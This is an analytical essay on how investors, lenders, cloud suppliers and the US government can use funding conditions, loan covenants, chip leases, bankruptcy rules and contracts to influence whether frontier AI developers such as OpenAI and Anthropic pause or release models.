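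In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from Thrive, SoftBank, the chipmaker Nvidia and others, including Microsoft. According to press reports at the time, the investors' stakes would become debt if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional for-profit company within two years. The CMA confirms that the investors bought "convertible interests", but its published decision does not include the conditions. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion, so if it had missed the deadline and the investors had insisted on repayment, it would have owed them nearly twice that year's revenue.

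Less than three months later, OpenAI announced its plan to restructure. The nonprofit would keep a large holding but, under the original plan, would no longer control the company.

SoftBank then offered much more money on a shorter deadline. In the spring of 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion to come first and the rest at the end of the year. SoftBank told its shareholders that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December.

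The conditions helped push OpenAI to restructure within about a year. They also weakened its bargaining position with Microsoft, whose approval it needed and which could wait longer. OpenAI might have restructured anyway, since it wanted to raise more capital on ordinary terms, but it would have had less reason to hurry.

The restructuring did not do everything in the original plan. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. SoftBank still paid in full once the restructuring closed, which suggests that it cared more about getting ordinary shares with no cap on their value than about removing the nonprofit from control. Investors with a strong condition on their funding had to accept a change that public officials wanted.

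None of the reported conditions concerned model safety. If anything, they gave OpenAI a reason to sell more, because a developer that expects to owe $6.6 billion has to earn or borrow the money, and delaying a product makes that harder.

The rounds show that a developer will make large changes to receive money it needs. An investor could similarly require an independent test before each release and make the next instalment depend on the result. But the investor could also waive that condition. An investor hoping for a return might pay despite a bad result if a competitor was about to launch.

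### Anthropic's shares after the listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 without giving up much control. According to thezvi, the prospectus published in October lists five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | Vote on ordinary matters and share in the company's value |
| N | Amazon and Google, among others | Share in the company's value without ordinary votes |
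| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect directors who will together form a majority of the board |
| F | The founders, collectively | Cast 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters |
| E | Employees | Vote on certain special matters |

Anthropic's founders hold a single Class F share and vote among themselves on how to use it. It carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. The share will eventually expire, but thezvi expects this to happen long after Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world.

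If Amazon or Google sells its Class N shares, they become Class A shares and the buyer can vote them. Amazon could protest a release by selling its shares. This might lower the share price and embarrass the company, but the buyers would have no more power than other members of the public.

Amazon and Google also could not put much pressure on Anthropic by refusing to invest again. OpenAI badly needed new money in 2024, but Anthropic had spent little of the $141.1 billion it had raised by the end of June 2026. Anthropic needs the two companies' chips far more than their money.

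The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic, and its main power is to choose directors. Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, none of the trustees had ever worked at Google. A board majority chosen by the Trust could delay a model, or dismiss a chief executive who refused to delay it. This power would be much more direct than anything Amazon or Google can do with their shares. However, the trustees would have to act through the directors, and directors who had approved a release might not change their minds in time.

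Anthropic's founders and employees can also overrule the Trust if they act together, according to thezvi. They would have a formal procedure for doing so, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 before the nonprofit board gave way. The Trust should become more powerful as founders leave, but thezvi considers it a body for good corporate governance and doubts that it is designed for AI safety.

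This arrangement protects Anthropic both from shareholders who want it to release models faster and from those who want it to stop. Whether that makes the public safer depends mostly on the founders' judgement. An outside investor who came to distrust that judgement could complain, sell or sue, but a court would be reluctant to second-guess an ordinary business decision.

### Stopping a release

The FTC's account of the cloud companies' control rights and the CMA's decisions on Microsoft and Amazon describe no case of an investor using a right to stop a model release. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the published versions leave out many details and the officials were looking for harm to competition. An investor might also have objected privately and persuaded a developer to wait.

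The closest events on record involve Microsoft. The CMA found that Microsoft's handling of OpenAI's computing supply had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds, but the published decision does not say what Microsoft did. The finding shows that an investor that is also the main supplier can hamper a deployment, but not that Microsoft intended to block one. The cause could have been a shortage of chips.

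Microsoft also had consent rights over some of OpenAI's commercial plans. In early 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, though the decision does not establish that Microsoft prevented it. The other company built its product anyway, using OpenAI's API like any other customer.

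## Default and early repayment: what lenders can do

A bank that lends to a frontier developer gets promises from the developer, called covenants, and remedies if the developer breaks them. It has no vote at shareholders' meetings and normally no say over which models the company releases. A developer can break a covenant without missing a payment. For example, if it has promised to hold at least $5 billion in cash, it may be in default if its balance falls to $4.9 billion.

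Some covenants require the borrower to do things such as send the lender its accounts each quarter, insure its property or obey the law. Others forbid actions such as selling major assets or pledging them to another lender. A financial covenant sets a number the borrower must meet, usually for cash, earnings or debt. A developer can break a financial covenant just by losing revenue if lenders test it every quarter, but not if they test it only when the developer wants to borrow more.

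### From a broken covenant to a demand for repayment

Lenders usually learn of a breach from the borrower, because its finance chief has to send them a signed compliance certificate after each quarter. Many agreements allow a cure period of about 30 days for a late report or a similar lapse. Financial covenants often have none, since a company can't change how much cash it held on a past date. Some agreements let shareholders put in new money soon afterwards, which then counts as if it had arrived in time.

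A breach that the borrower does not cure becomes an event of default. The lenders may then refuse to lend more, charge extra interest, or demand immediate repayment of the whole debt (acceleration). When many banks share a loan, those holding more than half of it normally have to agree before anyone can accelerate, so one bank that objected to a new model could not normally call in the loan alone.

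Lenders often agree to waive a default in return for a fee, a higher interest rate or tighter limits. In 2024, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents chips to AI developers, broke several terms of a $7.6 billion loan led by Blackstone, the *Financial Times* reported in March 2025. CoreWeave had missed no payments, but it had spent some of the money on expanding in Western Europe, which the loan did not allow. Its lenders waived the defaults and amended the loan.

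A default on a small loan can trigger repayment of larger ones. Suppose a developer owes $2 billion to a group of banks and $20 billion to bondholders, and breaks a covenant in the bank loan. If the bonds contain a cross-default clause, the bondholders may demand repayment too, although the developer has broken no promise to them. Many bonds contain a milder clause, called cross-acceleration, which lets the bondholders act only if the banks have demanded repayment. Under that clause, if the banks waive the breach, the bondholders cannot demand repayment because of it.

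If the developer can't find the money, it may lose the machines that run its models.

### Taking the collateral

A secured lender has a claim on particular property, called collateral. American commercial law lets the lender repossess the collateral after a default without going to court, if it does so peacefully, and then sell it on commercially reasonable terms. Racks of AI chips are harder to repossess than a car because they stand in a guarded building that often belongs to someone else. The lender therefore needs either a court order or the building owner's cooperation, which it may have arranged in advance. It may prefer to leave the racks where they are and find another tenant.

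A lender with a claim on all of a developer's assets would probably also have a claim on its model weights. Seizing the weights would not necessarily protect anyone, because the lender would want to sell them to the highest bidder, whose safeguards might be weaker than the developer's. To keep a dangerous model out of use, the lender would have to refuse every buyer and forgo the proceeds from what might be its most valuable collateral.

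### What bankruptcy law prevents

A developer that cannot meet a demand for repayment can file for bankruptcy. Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, its managers normally stay in charge and the business keeps running while they negotiate with creditors. Filing immediately triggers an "automatic stay", which bars creditors from suing for old debts or seizing collateral without the judge's permission. A lender can get permission if its collateral is losing value and the developer is not making up the loss. A lender whose collateral is chips could have a strong argument if newer chips soon make them obsolete.

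The Code also restricts ipso facto clauses, which end a contract because one party has become insolvent. AWS's standard terms, for example, list insolvency as a ground for suspension. Once the customer has filed for bankruptcy, a supplier generally can't enforce such a clause in a contract that both sides still have to perform. The restriction also covers clauses based on the customer's financial condition, so a lessor could not end a chip lease just because the developer's cash had fallen below a minimum. A supplier that acts before the filing is usually in a better position.

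This protection has exceptions. A bank doesn't have to honour an earlier promise to lend new money to a bankrupt company, and the protection may not cover contracts that can't legally be transferred without consent, such as many patent licences. A supplier can also ask the judge for permission to terminate on other grounds. If AWS wanted to cut off a bankrupt developer because its model was dangerous, it would probably have to show that its real reason was safety rather than unpaid bills.

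After filing for bankruptcy, the developer can choose which contracts to keep. It may keep a contract by making good its past defaults and showing that it can perform in future. If it rejects the contract, the supplier is left with a claim for damages, which may be worth only a fraction of its face value. The developer normally has to resume paying rent on leased equipment 60 days after the filing. It could therefore reject a contract for machines it no longer needed and keep the contracts for those that ran its best-selling model.

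Even a default big enough to bankrupt the company might leave the model on sale, because sales help to pay creditors. The bankruptcy stay doesn't prevent a regulator from enforcing a public safety law.

### Anthropic's bank credit and convertible notes

Anthropic's $15 billion credit facility is a revolver, so Anthropic can borrow, repay and borrow again for five years. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that the interest rate depends on Anthropic's credit rating, rising from 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark at an A rating to 1.25 points above it at BBB-, the lowest investment grade. The deal included guarantees and security, which the banks must release if two of the three main rating agencies rate Anthropic investment grade.

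The banks may not have to give up their claim on Anthropic's assets soon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that bond fund managers expect a rating one or two notches too low to require it. It is unclear from press accounts whether the claim covers Claude's weights.

Acceleration would matter little while Anthropic has not drawn on its revolving credit facility, because the banks would have no loan to call in. At the end of June, Anthropic's current debt was the $6.2 billion it owed Amazon in convertible notes, and it counted bank credit as still available in its September liquidity figure. If Anthropic broke a covenant before drawing on the facility, the banks could cancel it, which would remove about a tenth of that liquidity.

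The banks joined Anthropic's credit facility partly to improve their chances of a role in the company's share sale, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Pre-IPO Credit Facility Set To Climb Past $10 Billion*. Anthropic asked the most active banks to lend about $1.25 billion each. A bank that hoped to sell Anthropic's bonds later would probably think hard before declaring a default over a minor breach.

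Holders of convertible notes have even less reason to demand repayment while the shares they could receive are worth more than the debt. thezvi advises readers to treat Anthropic's existing notes as already converted. After conversion, a holder owns shares and no longer has a lender's remedies.

Broadcom's arrangement is different because Anthropic can pay the quarterly fees on its chip lease with convertible notes, up to a total of $42 billion, under a contract effective from 31 March 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a note normally carries 9% interest, but 13% if Anthropic issues it during a "Breach Period". The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash each quarter. According to UA.News, a failure to meet revenue conditions triggers the higher rate, and the notes may then convert into shares at 85%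 of the market price.

This is the clearest published link between Anthropic's revenue and the cost of its financing. If Anthropic withdrew a model over a safety concern and therefore missed the revenue conditions, it would pay about $650 million in first-year interest on $5 billion of new notes, instead of $450 million. Broadcom could also convert $850 million of debt into $1 billion worth of shares. Neither would require a loan default, and the reported condition appears to apply regardless of why revenue fell. Anthropic could avoid the higher rate by paying its rent in cash.

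Google can likewise tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, Rijo reports, but Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract.

### The chip-leasing companies

Anthropic is the tenant, not the borrower, in the $63 billion leasing deal that Blackstone and three banks announced in October. Two of its subsidiaries will rent Broadcom's chips and networking gear for five years. Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Sees Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026) reports that the parent company has guaranteed the rent, so Anthropic would still owe it if the subsidiaries failed.

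If Anthropic stopped paying and the racks were sold, senior lenders would collect first. Broadcom has promised to pay the difference if the racks sell for less than 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes on the lease. For example, if Anthropic owed $10 billion and the racks sold for $6 billion, Broadcom would pay $1.25 billion. If the senior lenders were owed $7.25 billion, the sale and Broadcom's payment together would repay them in full and leave nothing for the junior lenders. If the racks sold for $8 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the junior lenders would share the remaining $750 million.

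The junior debt is about $18 billion and yields more than 10%. Blackstone's funds hold roughly half of it, and Broadcom has made them no such promise. They therefore have more reason than the senior lenders to watch how Anthropic is doing and to look for a new tenant early. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, argues that lenders underestimate the resale value of AI chips, but his funds would bear much of the loss if he is wrong.

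Broadcom may keep the racks off the market. It has the option to become the tenant itself and, in some circumstances, to return the racks to the company that first sold them, for a price agreed in advance. If Broadcom became the tenant, the chips could keep running in the same building, and it might even let Anthropic keep using them on new terms. In any of these cases, the decision would depend on rent and resale value, and the lenders would have no obvious reason to ask what the chips were being used for.

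If Anthropic filed for bankruptcy, the automatic stay would initially keep the leasing company from taking back racks in Anthropic's possession. The parties might also argue over whether the contract was a true lease or a secured loan, a common dispute in equipment finance. The distinction matters because a lessee has to pay the agreed rent to keep the equipment, while a borrower may be able to keep it and repay a reduced secured debt over time.

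Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* reports that in an earlier leasing deal, Anthropic offered $4.6 billion of notes without Broadcom's backing, and that some lenders turned them down because they had not seen Anthropic's accounts in detail. Lenders who can't get ordinary financial figures are unlikely to get safety test results.

### xAI and SpaceX

xAI used a similar structure before SpaceX absorbed it. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that xAI was raising about $20 billion, including up to $12.5 billion of debt, through a separate company that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years. The lenders' security would be the chips themselves. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced a $3.5 billion financing for a fund run by Valor, an xAI investor, which was buying $5.4 billion of equipment to lease to an xAI subsidiary.

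The borrowing has since grown. Observer reports that Apollo and Goldman Sachs said on 20 November that they had increased another financing for SpaceX to about $44 billion. The money is for buying Nvidia chips and related equipment. In June, SpaceX also sold $25 billion of investment-grade bonds, a type of debt that usually has few financial covenants.

Because SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, a SpaceX default could in principle interrupt Claude. If Anthropic's workloads ran on chips that secured SpaceX's debt, lenders might be able to seize the chips even if Anthropic had paid its rent. Tenants often ask lenders to promise not to interrupt their use if the landlord defaults. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic has such a promise.

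SpaceX's lenders granted it a waiver in the *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Waiver* (2026), dated 2 March, about a month after SpaceX absorbed xAI. The title alone does not show that SpaceX had broken a covenant, because companies often seek a waiver in advance for a merger or new borrowing that their covenants would otherwise forbid.

Lenders who lose confidence can also sell their loans. The Bank of England said in November that some private credit funds were trying to sell part of their AI and data center holdings because they had so much money in the sector. A sale transfers the lender's rights to the buyer but does not directly affect the borrower's models.

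### Which covenants are public

An unusual number of these contracts are public. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement, including its credit agreement, a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. SEC rules let a company redact terms that are not material and that it treats as private, and Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements. The redacted terms include chip prices, several conversion prices and Google's revenue targets.

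CoreWeave has published loan contracts too. Its *Credit Agreement* (2026), dated 15 May, covers a loan to a subsidiary created to borrow, and it also omits text marked as commercially harmful to disclose.

Press accounts of Anthropic's bank agreement focus on its size, price, guarantees and security. They report no covenant on minimum cash or model safety. The best-documented performance test is the revenue condition in the Broadcom notes. No lender to Anthropic or SpaceX is publicly known to have made a loan conditional on safety tests.

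A borrower's ordinary promise to obey the law may be the loan covenant that comes closest to letting lenders object to a deployment. If a developer released a model in breach of a safety statute, its lenders could argue that it had also broken this covenant. Such covenants often cover only violations serious enough to threaten the borrower's finances, so one that led to a small fine might not count. They also don't cover releases that no law forbids.

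A stronger option for lenders is to adapt the sustainability-linked loan, in which the interest rate rises or falls according to whether the borrower meets targets such as cutting its carbon emissions. A bank could raise a developer's rate for releasing a model without an independent test. This would penalize skipping the test without threatening to bankrupt the company, though a developer expecting large profits might simply pay the higher rate.

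### How a safety pause can cause a default

A developer that halts a model loses revenue immediately but still has to pay for most of its computing power. According to the September draft of Anthropic's prospectus, about 80% of its planned infrastructure spending with six partners was either non-cancellable or take-or-pay, meaning that the customer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. CNA quotes Anthropic as saying of its Google contract, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

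In an invented example, a developer begins a quarter with $8 billion in cash. It normally earns $10 billion in revenue a quarter, owes $6 billion in fixed payments for compute and has $3 billion of other costs. Its lenders require it to have at least $5 billion in cash at the end of each quarter. One model brings in 60% of its revenue, and the developer finds a safety problem that may justify withdrawing that model.

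| Length of the halt | Revenue | Total payments | Cash at the end | Covenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | $10 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion | Met |
| Half the quarter | $7 billion | $9 billion | $6 billion | Met |
| Two-thirds of the quarter | $6 billion | $9 billion | $5 billion | Just met |
| The full quarter | $4 billion | $9 billion | $3 billion | Broken |
| The full quarter, with compute billed by use | $4 billion | $5.4 billion | $6.6 billion | Met |

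The last row assumes that the halt would cut the compute bill by 60%, from $6 billion to $2.4 billion. With that saving, the developer could withdraw the model for three months and still meet its covenant, compared with about two months under take-or-pay contracts.

The lenders in this example have never objected to the pause, and their contract has no safety terms. But managers deciding whether to put the model back on sale would know that a third month of the pause could put the company in default. They might accept a weaker fix, or restore their biggest customers' access to the model before they had finished testing it.

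A 30-day cure period would not help much. After the halt, the developer would again add $1 billion a quarter to its cash, so it would need two more quarters to get from $3 billion to the minimum. It would have to raise money or ask for a waiver. Spreading the halt over two quarters would only delay the breach. If the model was off sale for half of each quarter, cash would be $6 billion at the first test and $4 billion, below the minimum, at the second.

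The example may somewhat overstate the pressure. Some customers would switch to another of the developer's models, and subscribers might keep paying for a while. The developer could use the idle machines for research, unless it was worried about its own staff using the model. It could also ask the lenders in advance to disregard revenue lost during a safety pause. A careful lender would want an outsider to confirm the reason for the pause, because the developer might otherwise blame any bad quarter on one.

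Anthropic has warned investors about the same mismatch. Its revenue depends largely on use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could strain its cash and make defaults more likely, NDTV Profit reports. Customers stop paying for use when a model stops running, and Anthropic expects such payments to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

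### The example against Anthropic's cash

Anthropic currently has far more financial room than the invented developer. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Losing 60% of that revenue for a full quarter would cost it $10.2 billion. Its liquidity on 30 September was about $131.6 billion, excluding the $15 billion credit line, which banks might cancel after a default.

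A harsher test uses Anthropic's upcoming commitments, of which nearly $70 billion fall due within a year, or about $17.5 billion a quarter. Compute took roughly 58% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves about $7.7 billion for other operating costs. If those stayed the same, Anthropic would need around $25 billion a quarter. After a three-month halt of the model that earned 60% of its revenue, it would still have about $113 billion. With no revenue, it could operate for about five quarters. These figures are rough, partly because operating costs include items that don't use cash, such as staff shares.

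They also leave out the money raised in November. Hindustan Times reports that the share sale raised $81.3 billion and a private placement another $26 billion, although part of the first sum would have gone to shareholders who sold their own stock. A $5 billion minimum-cash covenant would have no practical effect on a company with this much money. Anthropic could afford a long safety pause in 2026 if its managers wanted one.

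That could change later in the decade. About $447.5 billion of the commitments fall due by the end of 2030, or roughly $29 billion a quarter from October 2027. Anthropic earned much less than that in the third quarter of 2026, so its plans depend on rapid growth. If growth slowed and Anthropic had spent most of its cash by 2029, a three-month pause could put it in a position like the invented developer's.

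Even now, lost sales may influence Anthropic's decisions more than any lender does. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic argued in its draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors could cite that duty to shareholders who complained about a pause, but it would not excuse the company from paying its rent.

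### What lenders did to ordinary borrowers

Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, studied what happens after a company breaks a financial covenant. They looked at loans to public American companies from 1994 to 2005 that set a minimum for the company's net worth or for the ratio of its short-term assets to its short-term debts. They compared companies that had fallen just below the minimum with companies just above it. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden difference in what they did next is probably due to the power the breach gave lenders.

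After a violation, quarterly investment fell by about 1% of the company's capital, which was a drop of about 13% from its earlier level. The fall was concentrated among companies whose lenders had more reason to distrust the managers or knew less about the business.

Roberts and Amir Sufi (2009), in *Control Rights and Capital Structure*, studied how companies' borrowing changed after they violated a financial covenant. In public companies' SEC filings, they found that more than a quarter of the companies had committed such a violation between 1996 and 2005. After a violation, net new borrowing dropped sharply, by somewhat less than 1% of assets per quarter, and stayed low. Lenders raised interest rates and offered less credit, and the borrowers rarely moved to another lender. Borrowing fell most where other sources of money were expensive.

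In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Greg Nini, David Smith and Sufi (2012) extended the search for covenant violations to all American nonfinancial companies that filed reports from 1996 to 2008. Between 10% and 20% were in violation in any given year. After a violation, companies bought fewer other companies, invested less, paid less to shareholders and replaced their chief executives more often, and their amended loan contracts were more restrictive. Their operating results and share prices then improved, and Nini, Smith and Sufi concluded that lenders had made the average violator more valuable.

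These results show that lenders can change what a company does without accelerating the debt. They are much weaker evidence on whether lenders would protect the public, because the studies measured value to investors, and a company can become more valuable by selling a product that harms other people.

Lenders who behaved the same way towards a frontier developer would probably try to cut its spending on new chips without interfering with its best-selling model. A 13% cut in investment might delay the next model, which could improve safety somewhat if that model was dangerous. But it might also reduce safety research, and lenders would want the current model to earn as much as possible.

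The effect is unlikely to be the same size for Anthropic today. Chava and Roberts measured what happens near a covenant threshold, and Anthropic appears to be far from any plausible one. It can also raise money from shareholders and suppliers, while the companies that lenders influenced most had few other sources of funding. Much of its financing consists of chip leases and commitments to buy cloud services, which these studies did not examine.

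Financial covenants have also become less of a constraint on borrowers in general. Griffin, Nini and Smith found in *Losing Control?* that the share of public American companies reporting a violation fell by roughly 70% between 1997 and 2016.

Lenders would also find it harder to get the chief executive replaced at Anthropic. At an ordinary company, they can let the board know that they would be more willing to grant a waiver under someone new. At Anthropic, they would have to persuade a board chosen largely by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

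## When a counterparty will use its right

A lender deciding whether to call in a loan and a cloud provider deciding whether to suspend a developer face much the same choice. Each weighs what it would gain by acting against what acting would cost. As a rough rule, the holder of a valid right will use it when:

*(its share of the harm × expected public harm) + private gain > lost profit + legal and reputational costs*

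Expected public harm is the damage that stopping the model would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that damage, so a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster counts as $10 billion. The holder's share is the part of this harm that it would suffer itself, perhaps through lawsuits from victims or attacks on its own systems. Private gain is whatever the holder would get from stopping the model even if the model were harmless, such as customers who switch to the holder's own model.

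Lost profit is what the holder earned from the developer, minus what it could earn from the same machines elsewhere. Legal costs depend largely on how easy the trigger is to prove. Reputational harm comes mostly from other customers, who may wonder whether the holder will cut them off next.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a cloud provider hosts a new model that carries $10 billion of expected public harm. Suspending the developer would cost the provider $1 billion in lost profit, legal fees and damaged reputation. The provider would bear 2% of that harm, or $200 million, and has no competing model to sell. It would lose a net $800 million by suspending the developer, so it leaves the model running, and other people bear the remaining $9.8 billion of expected harm.

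Now suppose the model is harmless but the provider sells a competing one. Suspending the developer still costs the provider $1 billion, but customers who switch would bring it $1.5 billion in profit. The provider suspends the developer and makes a net gain of $500 million. The public is no safer, and the developer's customers lose a service they wanted.

The table adds three variations on the first case.

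| Situation | Holder's share of the harm | Private gain | Cost of acting | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, no competing product | $0.2 billion | None | $1 billion | No |
| Harmless model, competing product | None | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Dangerous model, competing product | $0.2 billion | $0.9 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Dangerous model, supplier liable for 12% of the harm | $1.2 billion | None | $1 billion | Yes |
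| Dangerous model, another tenant waiting for the chips | $0.2 billion | None | $0.1 billion | Yes |

In the third row, the provider does what the public would want, but it would not have acted because of the danger alone. In the last row, the decision depends on the rental market for chips. If demand for chips fell and no other customer was waiting to rent them, the provider would leave the model running.

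The provider in the first case, with its 2% share and no private gain, would act only if the expected harm exceeded $50 billion. A law that made suppliers pay for more of the damage would lower that figure, but only so far, because a company can't pay more than it is worth.

The holder should count only the harm it can prevent by acting alone. If the developer could restore half its service on another company's machines, a suspension might prevent only $5 billion of the $10 billion in harm, and the provider's share would fall to $100 million. If a developer has five suppliers, each might wait for the others to act. The suppliers could agree to act together, but jointly refusing to serve a company that competes with some of them could break antitrust law.

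The rule simplifies real decisions. The holder has to estimate the harm, usually with much less information than the developer has. Its managers may also act out of conscience, a grudge or fear that a congressional committee will blame them for a disaster. A manager who believed a model could kill thousands of people might well accept a $1 billion loss to stop it. The rule is most useful for showing which facts would have to change before an ordinary commercial supplier would act.

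### Hold-up

The provider in the second case might do even better by accepting payment not to suspend the developer. If a suspension would cost the developer $8 billion, the developer would gain by paying any smaller sum to avoid it, and the provider would gain by accepting anything over $500 million. They might settle on a price increase worth about $4 billion.

Oliver Williamson explained in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) how a company becomes exposed to hold-up. Before signing a contract, a developer can choose among several cloud providers, and competition keeps the price down. It then spends a year adapting its software to one provider's chips. That work is worth much less with any other provider, so the developer can't easily leave, and its provider can ask for more money.

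A developer that expects this may refuse to adapt its software. Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the argument in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). No contract covers every future event, and the owner of an asset decides who may use it in the cases the contract does not cover. The other side therefore bargains from a weak position and has less reason to invest.

For example, a developer could spend $3 billion adapting its software to save $5 billion in running costs. If it expects the provider to take half of that saving through higher prices, it would keep $2.5 billion and lose $500 million on the project. It would go ahead if it owned the chips or had a long fixed-price contract.

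Developers therefore have a good commercial reason to want contracts that suppliers can't easily leave, such as the SpaceX agreements with their lock-in periods.

### Threats that nobody carries out

A threat to suspend a developer works best when the counterparty would gain by carrying it out. The provider in the first case would lose $800 million by suspending the developer, so a developer that knew this could ignore the threat.

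The developer may not know whether the provider would actually suspend its service if it released a model without outside testing. If it thought there was a 10% chance of this, and a suspension would cost it $8 billion, its expected loss would be $800 million. It should then be willing to delay the release for testing if the delay would cost less than that. The provider might get a safer model without suspending the service.

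Commercial demands can succeed without a lawsuit. Microsoft is not known to have sued over OpenAI's deal with Amazon, but the dispute led Microsoft and OpenAI to renegotiate their contract.

If a developer gives in to a threat of suspension, there is no suspension to report, and the two companies will often prefer to keep the threat private. The small number of known suspensions therefore does not prove that the right to suspend has little effect. We also cannot tell from the public record whether the private threats were about safety or money.

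### Moving control after a bad result

*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) examines when an investor should be able to overrule a founder. In its model, the founder values both money and running the business, while the investor cares only about money. The two cannot write a contract that specifies the right decision for every future situation, but they can agree that a signal a court could check, such as the company's profit, will determine who decides.

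The founder stays in charge unless the signal is bad, in which case control passes to the investor, who is more willing than the founder to sell or close a failing business. A loan works in roughly the same way, and the studies of covenant violations found that lenders used the power they gained from violations to change how companies were run.

A contract could use a safety test as its signal. If an outside laboratory found that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the right to decide on the model's release would move from the developer to someone else. The parties would have to agree on the laboratory, the test and the pass mark in advance, and the test would have to be one that the developer could not train its model just to pass.

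Choosing who should take over is harder. Aghion and Bolton's investor is a sensible choice for a failing company because it wants to save the remaining money. After a bad safety result, a cloud provider that bears 2% of the harm and loses money from any delay has little more reason to be careful than the developer had, so control would have to pass to someone who gained nothing from the release.

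### Several suppliers, portable software and leased buildings

A developer can protect itself against hold-up by making sure it can move to another provider quickly. Suppose a second provider could take over the developer's work within a week of a suspension, cutting its loss from $8 billion to $600 million. The developer would then pay the first provider no more than $600 million to keep the service running. Few customers would switch to the first provider's own model after such a short outage, so that provider might no longer gain anything by carrying out its threat.

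Software largely determines how easily a developer can move a model to a different family of chips. Engineers usually write a model in a general programming framework, and a compiler translates it for a particular family. However, the most heavily used calculations often need hand-tuned code for each family. The developer must also retest the model after a move, because small differences in how chips round numbers can affect its answers. Anthropic has already done much of this work for the Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips it uses.

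Software that can run on different suppliers' machines is less useful when all the machines are in use. A developer that buys a quarter of its capacity from each of four suppliers and uses all of it would lose a quarter of its computing if one supplier withdrew. Anthropic evidently still considers itself exposed to its suppliers. According to NDTV Profit, the company warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might restrict its access to computing or charge more for it.

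Leasing data centers directly is another way to depend less on those three companies. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A landlord that sells no competing AI model would probably gain less from a shutdown than Google would. The lease will probably deal mostly with rent, and may give the landlord no right to object to what the tenant runs.

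All three kinds of protection also work against a supplier with genuine safety concerns, because a developer that can escape a price increase within a week can restore a dangerous model just as quickly.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

A government can give a supplier a further reason to stop serving a developer by threatening to penalize the supplier's own business if it continues. The supplier then has a reason to stop even if it sees no danger in the model. The Trump administration put Anthropic's business partners in this position in February 2026.

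The dispute began over the military's use of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

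These restrictions were contractual rights that Anthropic held against a customer. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the usage policy on the department's systems. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He also said he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Using the Act implied that Claude was essential, even though the supply chain label implied it was too risky to use.

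Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He expected Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's post required them to stop renting computers to Anthropic and stop selling Claude. If they had obeyed, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing and nearly half its sales. They would have had to either find grounds for stopping in their contracts with Anthropic or breach those contracts.

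The formal documents that followed were narrower. Hegseth signed a designation on 3 March under two statutes. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contracts. The documents barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but not from using it elsewhere or selling Anthropic computing power. Hegseth did not withdraw his earlier post, so contractors had to guess whether the wider ban still applied.

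### How contractors and cloud companies responded

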